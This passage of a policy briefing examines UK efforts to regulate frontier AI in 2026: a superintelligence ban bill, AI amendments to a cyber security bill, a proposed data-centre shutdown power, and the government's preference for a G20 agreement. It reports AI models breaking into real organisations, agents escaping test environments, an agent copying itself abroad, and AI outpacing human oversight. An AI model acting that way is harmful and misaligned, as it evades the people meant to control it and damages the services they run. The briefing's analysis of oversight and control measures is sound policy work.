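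#### Is the trigger too vague?

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) made this objection to the American bill, arguing that, by its sponsors' own account, existing AI already had the traits it would ban. The objection applies less to the British definition of superintelligence, because no current system seems able to overcome the British state by itself. It applies more to the four precursor skills, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into real organisations in the summer and so clearly had at least one of them.

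The draft partly addresses this by letting ministers set thresholds and tests, and by requiring them to keep each company's burden proportionate to the risk. But a court could still decide that a company below the thresholds had materially improved a dangerous skill. That is too uncertain for a crime with a life sentence. Parliament could solve much of the problem by reserving the harshest penalties for people who knowingly try to build a superintelligence and treating other offences as breaches of safety rules.

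#### Would it matter if other countries carried on?

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a British ban would directly stop only a small part of the work. Google DeepMind could also move its research abroad. Supporters accept that a domestic ban would not be enough, so the bill includes the duty to seek a treaty. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, has argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the United States should ban superintelligence at home, make agreements with other countries, and deter anyone from building it.

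Lord Hunt has a good reason to think that rival countries might agree to stop. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he argued that a country racing for military advantage might lose control of its own armed forces' AI, which no government wants. This argument works if governments believe that they would lose control. A government that expected to stay in control would have a strong reason to build superintelligence first, and might not believe a rival's promise to stop. A treaty would therefore need inspections that could detect secret work. The bill's records of who uses large amounts of computing power could help detect it in Britain, but most of the relevant data centres are elsewhere.

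Britain also has less to lose from a ban than the United States, which makes its example less persuasive to the US government. It might still help by drafting a treaty and offering AISI's expertise.

#### What would Britain give up?

Sobel and ControlAI argue that Britain would lose little from a ban, because it could keep the specialised AI that helps with science, medicine and public services. Sobel argued in the LabourList article that a ban would redirect the industry towards valuable uses. Their argument is convincing for the drug-design system, which needs none of the four skills.

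It is less convincing for general-purpose models, whose abilities tend to improve together. A model that gets better at writing software usually gets better at finding its flaws, and so at hacking. The draft would therefore make ministers include rules on abilities that are likely to transfer to the dangerous skills, even if they are harmless in themselves. Strict enforcement could hold back the coding assistants that many British companies use, while loose enforcement might let models continue to become more dangerous. The bill's effects therefore depend largely on regulations that nobody has written.

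### What happened on 13 November?

Parliament listed the bill's second reading for Friday 13 November, but MPs probably never reached it. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) shows at least four private members' bills ahead of it, on planning, cancer, health in coastal communities and gambling. Debate on these Fridays stops at 2.30 p.m., and the first one or two bills often take up most of the day.

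At that point a clerk reads out the titles of the remaining bills. A bill can pass its second reading without debate if nobody objects, but a single shout of "Object" stops it, and its sponsor has to choose another day. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 11th July 2025* (2025) shows this happening to one bill after another. MPs had begun debating the Climate and Nature Bill in January 2025, but they put it off until 29 May 2026. The session ended before then, so the bill lapsed.

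Sobel's bill will probably end the same way. Sobel can keep naming new dates, but the Commons gives priority on the later Fridays to bills that have already passed second reading, and the government could arrange for someone to object each time. The bill will lapse at the end of the session, probably in late 2027. To get further, Sobel would need to persuade ministers to adopt part of it, draw a high place in the next session's ballot for private members' bills, or find a government bill that MPs could amend to include some of its clauses.

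## Could the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill be used to regulate AI?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could be used to regulate AI, but only in part. It is a government bill to protect essential services, such as hospitals and power companies, from cyber attacks and other computer failures. Ministers could use it to control how those services use AI, and perhaps to regulate some of the companies that supply it. It would give them much less control over how developers train, test and release their models, and Burnham acknowledged on 30 November 2026 that it did not fully address AI. Members of both Houses have been trying to add AI measures to it since February because no other government bill before Parliament is as closely related to AI.

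### What does the bill cover?

Britain's current rules, the Network and Information Systems Regulations, date from 2018 and implemented EU law. They require organisations in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. They also cover online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services. Each sector has its own regulator.

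The bill would extend the rules to large data centres, companies that run other organisations' IT, and companies that control large amounts of electricity demand remotely. Regulators could also designate a business as a "critical supplier" if essential services depended on it. Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and could face tougher penalties if they did not, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

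Ministers deliberately kept the bill's scope narrow. On 6 January 2026 Narayan told MPs that the government had focused on services whose failure would pose an "imminent threat to life", as Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate* records. The rules would not cover Jaguar Land Rover and Marks & Spencer, which both suffered very costly attacks in 2025, or most frontier developers. Google would have duties as a cloud provider, but these would concern the security of its cloud service, not how it tests Gemini.

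MPs passed the bill on 16 June, and peers began examining it in detail on 1 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Lords added a clause on AI proposed by the government, and MPs debated the bill again in late November. It had not become law by the start of December.

MPs and peers who want to use the bill to regulate AI can't always get a vote on their amendments. In the Commons, the Speaker chooses which amendments MPs may vote on. MPs voted on three amendments on 16 June, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), and a proposed power to shut down AI systems was not among them. In the Lords, peers examined the bill in Grand Committee, where a single objection defeats an amendment. Peers mostly use that stage to get ministers to explain their position,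 and can insist on a vote later, at report stage.

### Learning from AI incidents

The earliest proposal came from Ben Spencer, a Conservative technology spokesman, on 5 February, more than five months before the Hugging Face incident became public. His amendment would have required organisations reporting an incident to tell the regulator if a machine-learning system had failed in a way that was new to the sector, even if they had prevented any harm (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). The amendment was not in the bill that reached the Lords.

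On 16 June MPs debated another amendment, which would have required the government's cyber incident response team to pass technical information about AI-related incidents to AISI within 72 hours. Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, later proposed that AISI should be able to ask digital companies for follow-up reports.

These were good, modest proposals. A hospital regulator that receives one odd report about an AI agent might not recognise it as part of a pattern, whereas AISI could compare it with reports from railways and power companies. However, the reports would come from the organisations that suffered the incidents, and none of these amendments would have required a developer to report that its own model had escaped from a test.

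### Legal powers for AISI

Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer and engineer, tabled amendments 12, 85 and 86 on AISI's powers. Mondaq links them to the Hugging Face break-in.

Amendment 12 would have required online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services that rely on an AI product to follow guidance from AISI as well as from the data protection regulator (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). This made sense because AISI knows far more than the regulator about how AI systems fail. But the duty would have applied to the companies that use a model, and AISI would still have had no right to examine the model itself.

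Baroness Kidron's amendments would have affected AI developers more directly. One would have added "an AI product or service" to the list of regulated digital services, to find out whether ministers thought the list already included chatbots and AI agents. If the list did include them, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to protect the systems behind their British services and report serious incidents affecting them. Another amendment would have let AISI or the data protection regulator bring a small company under the rules if its service posed a risk out of proportion to its size.

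Some peers wanted to go much further. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled amendment 98, which refers to a proposed clause titled "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers", according to UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026). This approach would be faster, because AISI already has the staff and the bill is already before Parliament, while the Business Committee's new regulator could hardly begin work before 2028. But the committee had good reason to keep AISI apart from enforcement, and a cyber security law is a poor basis for an AI regulator. Such a law could justify inspecting a model that might attack the electricity grid, but hardly one that might help someone make a biological weapon.

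The government did not take up the idea, and it later made no commitment to the human rights committee's proposal for a statutory AISI.

### Lord Birt's single regulator and Lord Holmes's amendments

Lord Birt, a former director-general of the BBC, thought the bill left too much of the economy unprotected and proposed replacing the fragmented system with an Office for Cyber Resilience. Mondaq reports that the office would have had a wide remit and could have recommended bringing new sectors under the rules as threats emerged.

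For AI, it would have the same advantages as a single AI regulator, with one team of specialists and a view across sectors. The government rejected a single regulator. A minister told peers on 14 July that the government's general view was that "we regulate only where we must".

Birt and Lord Londesborough also wanted to regulate companies that create or distribute software. This would probably have covered the larger AI developers, but also many companies whose products have nothing to do with essential services.

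Lord Holmes supported Birt and recalled proposing a single AI regulator in his own bill. Several of his amendments would have made ministers more accountable for their new powers. One, tabled with Viscount Camrose and Lord Markham, would have required ministers to report each year on orders that followed from compulsory checks on technology contracts, and to give reasons. Holmes and Clement-Jones also wanted ministers to review the law every three years instead of every five. These amendments matter for AI, though they do not mention it, because the bill leaves so much to ministers.

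### What did the government add?

Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK gov floats new essential services measures* that the government proposed new powers over risky technology suppliers in August. Baroness Lloyd of Effra tabled them in the Lords. A minister could order an organisation that provides essential services to stop using, remove or disable another company's product if it created a risk to national security. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate, and it could cover both British and foreign suppliers.

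The text refers to "goods, services or facilities" and does not single out AI, but an AI model that a company provides over the internet is a service. A minister could therefore tell a water company to stop using a particular model. Ministers could also require organisations to submit some contracts for approval before signing them. In urgent cases, they could make the regulations that set out who is subject to these orders without Parliament's prior approval, but the regulations would lapse unless both Houses approved them within 28 days, not counting longer parliamentary breaks.

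On 12 October Narayan promised amendments on AI itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that they would cover "loss-of-control" risks, the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and proper reviews of what had gone wrong. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, told ITPro that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", and that any reporting duty might apply only to victims of incidents (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

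The government tabled its AI amendment a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it was meant to help ministers understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Regulations would follow consultation with industry.

Commentators disagreed about how much power this gave ministers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and punish those that refused. Smith wrote that a developer could become a critical supplier because an energy company or data centre used its model. In *Cyber security*, Jack Miller of the company HelmGuard described the clause more narrowly, as letting the government gather information when an incident resulted from a "loss of oversight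 or control" of an AI agent. Miller wrote that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all.

Both descriptions could be accurate, since a clause can apply only after certain incidents and still let ministers demand a great deal from the companies involved. Even on Smith's reading, an incident involving an essential service seems more likely to trigger the clause than a decision to release a new model. The clause might therefore help ministers investigate a failure, but it is not the pre-release testing law that Labour promised in 2024.

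Smith also worried that more regulation would delay British access to the best models, and cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI. It found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so the delayed and withheld releases there must have had other causes and are weak evidence about the effect of this clause.

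Smith's complaint about scrutiny is stronger. The government introduced the clause after the Lords had finished examining the bill in detail. MPs debated it in November, but when Onwurah asked for an example of an incident it would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Members should not have to approve a power when the minister cannot give an example of its use.

### What could ministers add later?

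Much of the bill's effect on AI would depend on secondary legislation, meaning rules that ministers make under an Act. According to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), ministers would have broad powers to bring new sectors under the rules and to make new regulations on the security and resilience of regulated services. For example, they might require hospitals to monitor AI agents that have access to patient records and to be able to disconnect them.

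Ministers could also act through a statutory code of practice. In September Narayan said they would consider whether it should deal with increasingly autonomous AI. The alternatives were the Cyber Assessment Framework, a set of standards for judging how well an organisation manages cyber risk, and technical guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre.

Ministers might try to use these powers to regulate frontier developers directly by designating the supply of AI models to essential services as a separate sector. A developer could then have to secure its models and report incidents that threatened its British customers. But the rules would have to concern the security of computer systems, so they could not easily cover AI models that discriminate or help people make weapons. Regulations on training in California would be very hard to enforce.

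MPs would have little say over the wording of these rules. Lord Clement-Jones proposed that ministers should normally consult the public for at least eight weeks before issuing a code or regulations under the bill. Consultation would be particularly useful for AI, because a badly written rule could also cover ordinary software. He also wanted companies to be able to appeal to a tribunal against penalties for disobeying national security orders, as the Lords Constitution Committee had recommended.

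### The power to shut down AI

Alex Sobel's new clause 12 would have allowed ministers to take a "last-resort" power to shut down data centres or AI systems. Supporters, including ControlAI, call this a "kill switch". In a debate on 2 June, Sobel told MPs that "there is no big red button to shut down a data centre", according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026).

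Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the clause. A minister could have used the power if there were reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- something had compromised a computer system covered by the rules
- an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this
- the result was reasonably likely to be large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security or large-scale harm to human life

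Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment, set up secure communications with the government and hold regular emergency exercises. Failing to do so would have been a crime. After a shutdown, a data centre could not have reopened until it had reported on what happened and taken steps to stop it from happening again.

Sobel wanted the power to cover the development of superintelligence in British data centres, and to be available when there was enough evidence that something would go wrong. But the text applied only to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, and only after a system had been compromised. It would probably not have applied to a developer that lost control of an unreleased model in London.

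MPs did not vote on the clause. In the Lords, Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power and called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The Cabinet Office rejected the idea, telling BBC News that the UK could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing AI, Mondaq reports.

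#### What could it stop?

The Cabinet Office was right about the limits, but a power that works only in Britain could still prevent harm in Britain. The government's proposed power over suppliers would work in some cases where a shutdown order would not. The table compares the two powers, assuming that each situation threatened national security.

| Situation | Sobel's shutdown power | The government's power over suppliers |
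|---|---|---|
| An AI agent running in a London data centre disrupts several hospitals that use it | Could shut down the agent or the whole data centre | Could make the hospitals stop using it |
| The same agent runs in a data centre in Virginia | No effect | Could still make the hospitals stop using it |
| Criminals abroad attack the hospitals with a model they have downloaded | No effect | No effect, because the hospitals are not using the model |
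| A developer loses control of an unreleased model in a London data centre | Probably no effect | No effect unless an essential service uses the model |

A shutdown power would be most useful when an AI system was doing damage from a known place in Britain. If an agent had copied itself to several countries, turning off the British copies might slow it down but would not stop it. Some commentators therefore believe that a kill switch needs international agreement on when and how to use it. The companies' promises to withdraw unsafe models are also limited, because the companies cannot recall copies that other people control.

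Speed is another problem. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had harmful software running on real systems within about an hour, and AISI took three days to notice what its own agents were doing. A minister cannot order a shutdown before somebody has detected the problem, identified the system responsible and found the data centre. Better monitoring might prevent more harm than a shutdown power, though the emergency exercises in Sobel's clause would at least have shown how long a shutdown took.

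#### What damage could it do?

A data centre may host banks, shops and hospital records alongside an AI system, so shutting down the whole site could cause the kind of disruption the power was meant to prevent. Turning off only the AI system would be much safer, but an operator that rents space to other companies may not know which machines are running it.

Attackers could also target the power. In the June debate, the chair of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy said Norway and Denmark had discovered that hundreds of buses imported from China had kill switches. A British switch for data centres would be under British control, but a hostile state that gained access to it, or convincingly faked an order, could do serious damage.

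A minister might also misuse the power. The conditions would have ruled out shutting down a chatbot merely because it embarrassed the government. But a minister could exaggerate a real incident, and closing a data centre might take news sites and campaign groups offline along with the AI. Sobel's clause would have provided some protection by requiring ministers to explain an order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses.

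Those safeguards needed strengthening. The clause did not require a minister to take advice from AISI or the National Cyber Security Centre before making an order, and it set no time limit on orders. It let companies go to the High Court if officials closed premises or switched off systems to enforce the rules, but did not clearly let them challenge the original shutdown order there. A better version would require written expert advice, require ministers to try the smallest effective shutdown first, and make each order expire after a few days unless a court or Parliament extended it.

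Britain's dependence on foreign technology makes all of this harder. Onwurah reminded MPs in June that the US government had recently withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Washington can therefore already cut off British users without British ministers' agreement. If hospitals or power companies could not operate without such a model, ministers would also hesitate to turn it off, even in an emergency. They could reduce this problem by using the bill's existing powers to make regulations requiring essential services to keep working without their AI systems and to practise doing so.

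## Why does the government want an international agreement before a British law?

Burnham's government argues that Britain can do little about frontier AI by legislating on its own, because the dangers cross borders and most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. It wants the G20 group of the world's largest economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree common safeguards. On 30 November 2026 Burnham indicated to MPs that this agreement should come before further British legislation, and ministers have set no timetable for a bill.

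### Narayan's case in July

The government was already cautious about a law before Burnham took office. On 8 July, about two weeks earlier, Narayan gave evidence to what was then the Business and Trade Committee. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, pointed out that AISI could not make companies submit their models, and asked whether relying on American goodwill was satisfactory.

Narayan replied that the outcome mattered more than the legal mechanism. According to the Business and Trade Committee's transcript, he knew of no country, at least outside the United States, that had used a law to secure access to models before their release. Britain could already test the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, which no other country except the United States could do. AISI had won this access through its expertise, so he wanted a good reason before changing the method. He did not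 rule out legislating later.

Maynard thought the access was worth less than this suggested. He told the minister that AISI had been unable to verify how well OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5 worked, and that it had only interim results for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period was so short. Narayan disputed this and offered the committee more detail, but also called Britain's access "very tenuous". Two months later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access.

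Maynard then quoted a government report, *AI Scenarios 2030*, which warned of "potentially even existential harms" if governments did not intervene. Narayan answered that this was unlikely but too serious to ignore. He mainly argued that Britain had to prepare to withstand dangerous AI and could not rely on containing it, because the country had no legal power over the increasingly capable open models coming out of China.

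### From the summer to the party conference

Burnham did not come into office with a plan for AI. In his first week, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that they expected him to struggle to balance domestic priorities with a more hostile world. LBC reported that he later told MPs he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had.

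Burnham inherited an interest in international cooperation. In April Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She wanted these countries to help shape a technology dominated by the United States and China. Burnham's G20 plan is more ambitious because the United States and China are both members.

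In September ministers gave a fuller account of their approach to regulation, though not in an official policy paper. Byrne wrote to Narayan about this approach on 16 September. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation but had published an article in The Times, and he enclosed a copy as a statement of the government's approach. The Conservatives had published a white paper on the subject in 2023 and invited responses. The article gave MPs much less to examine, and the government did not have to answer comments on it.

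At the Labour conference later that month, Burnham promised to put AI "centre stage" during the G20 presidency and to develop a new global code. Narayan told an event there that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. The country lacked the energy and data centres to build one, he said, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

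John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed work in Britain risks a lawsuit from the owners but is unlikely to commit a crime. It can train lawfully on material it owns or has licensed. Copyright law also does little about models that companies train elsewhere. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for copying its pictures to train an image generator, then dropped that part of its case because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

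The argument about data centres conflicts with the government's plans, because ministers can't rely on a shortage of computing power for protection while they are trying to end it. In July Narayan told MPs that he had negotiated for 100,000 specialised AI chips to come to Britain, the largest such deployment in Europe, and that the country needed far more computing power.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

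By the time Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee on 30 November, AI had become an urgent domestic problem. The previous Friday, attackers had struck the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits. Officials took services offline as a precaution, following a plan they had rehearsed. Payments continued, but people could not make or update claims online. Burnham told the committee that there was no evidence so far that the attackers had taken personal data.

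He said the speed and nature of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools, but investigators had not established who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Downing Street did not name the AI model, so nobody can tell yet whether stricter rules for frontier developers would have made the attack harder. If the attackers used an open-weight model, rules on access to closed models would have made no difference.

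Burnham also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He said the reports came from public bodies and private companies, but did not break the figure down. Some of the increase may reflect victims becoming better at recognising AI or more willing to report attacks. That is unlikely to explain such a large jump, but without the monthly totals it is hard to know how many attacks were involved.

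Burnham ordered an urgent investigation, an expert review at the DWP and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. According to 10 Downing Street, the government would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to commit itself to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government services. The bill was meant to protect essential services, but it might not have covered the DWP, which pays millions of people's pensions. The October Budget had also set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Ministers were therefore willing to strengthen Britain's own defences without waiting for the G20, and wanted to wait only before placing new duties on developers.

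### What AISI told the Prime Minister

Burnham then read to MPs from de Zoete and Burnikell's (2026) *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. In the letter, dated 29 November, AISI's two directors told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

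The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the next day, explains why. AI agents already write code, repair research software and run experiments, while people set the priorities and judge the results. A better model can do more of this work, which helps its developer build an even better one. Recursive self-improvement would begin when the process no longer needed people. Even before then, new abilities such as hacking could emerge faster than anyone could measure them or test safeguards against them.

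The letter gave figures for how far this had gone, as the business magazine Inc. Russia reported:

- At Anthropic, Claude models did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision. In February the figure was less than 1%.
- At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day. At the start of the year it was about half a day.
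- In September, OpenAI's agents would have cost about twice as much as its researchers' pay, excluding shares, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

Anthropic had not recorded any model development that ran without people. Much of the data came from the companies' own estimates. Hours of agent work are also a poor measure of useful research, since an agent can spend many hours on an experiment that a good researcher would never have run. De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledged that shortages of computing power and training data, and AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, might slow progress.

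They also worried about partial automation. If agents produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and a mistake those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so governments could learn late what the best models can do.

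The letter was blunter about safeguards. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quoted its warning that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The techniques may still work, but the lack of evidence is a good reason not to leave the decision to continue entirely to companies racing one another.

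### The four principles and the Manchester Compact

Burnham told the committee that he was "drawing a line in the sand", and set out four principles as the start of an international discussion:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- **Transparency:** developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
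- **Independent verification:** independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham said these experts might work inside the companies.
- **AI for good:** people get the benefits of AI in fields such as science and medicine, and developers keep it away from those who would misuse it.

He wants G20 leaders to adopt these ideas in a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when they meet in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027. AISI will publish proposed international standards in time for the earlier G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. The standards, which will be voluntary according to Inc. Russia, will cover how developers monitor frontier models, how open they are about automated research, and how they manage risk.

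Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and asked the companies to let AISI help with independent evaluation of their models. He will chair a new Cabinet committee to manage the opportunities and risks of AI. That should help with the confusion left by the abolition of DSIT, since a Prime Minister can settle disputes between departments.

Liam Byrne welcomed the principles and said they echoed his committee's report, but he also asked whether the companies would go along with them (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He noted that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator had published about its use of AI for safety work. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry now thought governments had to intervene. This was a good answer to whether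 the companies wanted rules, but it did not address Byrne's example, in which a company that supports outside evaluation still controlled what the public could read.

When MPs asked whether there would be an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He said ministers could add some requirements through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but acknowledged that it did not fully address AI. He also accepted that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the Manchester summit because the technology was moving so fast.

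### What has happened since the session?

In the days that followed, the government kept to this position while the evidence of risk grew. On 1 December AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, the hardest cyber attack test it had built. It simulates the network of a company with sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months preparing the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed it without help in a little over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The simulated network had no human defenders, and AISI had removed the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, so a well-defended company would be harder to break into. But AISI thought the models could probably do more than the test had shown.

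The next day Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case an attack made their main one unavailable, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* The advice followed from his argument in July that the country must be able to withstand attacks it cannot prevent. It is sensible, but it protects people only if the second bank uses different systems from the first.

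Reynolds also argued against Britain legislating alone in his BBC interview in early December. The government planned to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December, but by the end of the week it had not announced an AI bill.

### Do the risks cross borders?

The dangers of frontier AI clearly cross borders. By October, according to Breese, AI agents from American companies had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. An attacker can direct a model from anywhere, and a model that escaped human control in California would not stay there. A British law could at most reduce the number of places such a danger might come from.

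But governments regulate many risks that cross borders. Britain certifies its own airlines and inspects its own nuclear plants, although a crash or a radiation leak abroad can also harm British people. International aviation rules work because each country enforces them on its own companies. An international risk is therefore a reason to seek an agreement, but not to delay national law until there is one.

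Some of the risks also begin in Britain. If a company lost control of an unreleased model in London, the problem would at first be domestic, and a British inspector could visit its office that day. American or Chinese law might not apply to the company's work there.

### Are the leading developers beyond British law?

In July Narayan told MPs that none of the three companies whose models AISI tests was in Britain "from an incorporation or training point of view". That is broadly true of OpenAI and Anthropic, but not of Google DeepMind, which began as a British company in 2010 and has kept its headquarters in London since Google bought it in 2014. Its parent is American and most of Google's data centres are abroad, so Narayan may well be right about where it trains its models. But many of the people who design those models work in London, and British law applies to what they do there.

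This gives Britain an advantage that other middle powers lack. Parliament could require a company that directs frontier research from London to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and let inspectors see its safety evidence, wherever its computers are. These duties would be much easier to enforce on a company with senior managers in Britain than on one with only a sales office there.

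A law that covered only research done in Britain would affect Google DeepMind far more than its rivals, and Google could move staff to California. Britain would then lose some of the few people who understand frontier models, including people AISI might hire. This is a good reason for Parliament to start with duties that apply to every company offering a frontier model in Britain, and to be more careful about limits on training.

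### What could a British law achieve alone?

Parliament can set conditions that an AI company must meet before it sells a model to people in Britain, even if the company's laboratory is in California. In the same way, an American drug company needs a British licence to sell its medicines in Britain even if it makes them in New Jersey. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, made a similar suggestion after the November session, telling ITPro that ministers should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the UK.

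This approach would have had little effect on the dispute over Mythos 5.1. Parliament could have banned Anthropic from selling the model in Britain until AISI had tested it, but Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations. A condition on market access works when a company wants British customers, but it gives the government no right to see a model that the company keeps in its own country. It therefore suits rules on testing and reporting released products much better than rules on the internal use that worried de Zoete and Burnikell.

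#### The European Union

The EU already has a law on general-purpose models, and it applies to foreign developers that offer them in Europe. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Narayan told MPs in July, less than a month before these powers took effect, that no country outside the United States had statutory access to models before release.

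They do not fully overturn his point, because the EU's rules mainly concern models already on the market. The first real test of this limit may come soon. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. If the Commission wins that argument, it will show that a foreign government can regulate at least some of what happens inside an American laboratory.

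Developers have not abandoned Europe so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, and Meta refused but still does business there. The EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 69 million, so a company has more reason to put up with European rules than British ones. But Britain could accept the documents that developers already prepare for Brussels, and companies would then have little reason to leave because a British law would add little work.

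#### The Online Safety Act

Britain's experience of regulating foreign websites has been mixed. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine companies based abroad, and in serious cases it can ask a court to order payment firms, advertisers and internet providers to stop dealing with them.

In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan refused to pay, and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Elon Musk's X after users made sexualised images of real people with its Grok chatbot. X restricted the feature within days, though other governments were also putting pressure on it.

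4chan and X responded differently mostly because X had more to lose in Britain. 4chan had no staff or significant business there, while X had users, advertisers and an office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also have British staff and paying customers, so they are much more likely to respond as X did. A developer that only posts its model online for anyone to download is closer to 4chan's position.

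#### Open-weight models

A British law would be weakest against open-weight models from abroad. Parliament could forbid British companies to host or use a dangerous one, but a criminal who had already downloaded it could ignore the ban. In December 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were especially hard to protect from misuse, and that the gap in ability between them and closed models had narrowed considerably, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

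Narayan is therefore right that testing American models will not be enough. But an international agreement would have the same weakness unless China signed it and enforced it on its own developers. Regulating American models is still useful despite the Chinese ones, because the best closed models are some months ahead, which gives hospitals and banks time to repair their systems before criminals can get similar tools.

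#### The cost in access and investment

The risk that companies would withhold models, as Meta did in the EU, depends on what the law requires. A duty to report incidents, which OpenAI supports, is unlikely to drive OpenAI out of Britain, but a power to ban a model after its developer has spent billions on it would be more likely to make companies leave or withhold models.

Ministers also worry about investment. In July Narayan said that the government's AI growth zones, areas where it speeds up planning and power connections for data centres, had attracted more than £28 billion of private money. The companies that build data centres care a lot about electricity prices and planning permission, and customers in Britain will want computing power whether or not OpenAI has to report a failed test. A light duty on a few AI developers should not deter many of the companies building data centres.

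Retaliation by the US government is a more serious possibility. In December 2025 Washington suspended a technology agreement with Britain during wider trade disputes. The White House has also shown that it can interrupt AISI's access to American models with a request to the companies. If ministers think a British law would annoy President Trump enough for him to do either again, they have a reason to hesitate. But they have not said so in public, and this argument differs from the claim that a British law would not work.

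Ritchie made the opposing case in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, arguing that Labour's 2024 promise of binding rules was based largely on what models might one day do, and that models can now do those things. Ritchie thought keeping the promise would be both good policy and good politics.

### Can the G20 agree by November 2027?

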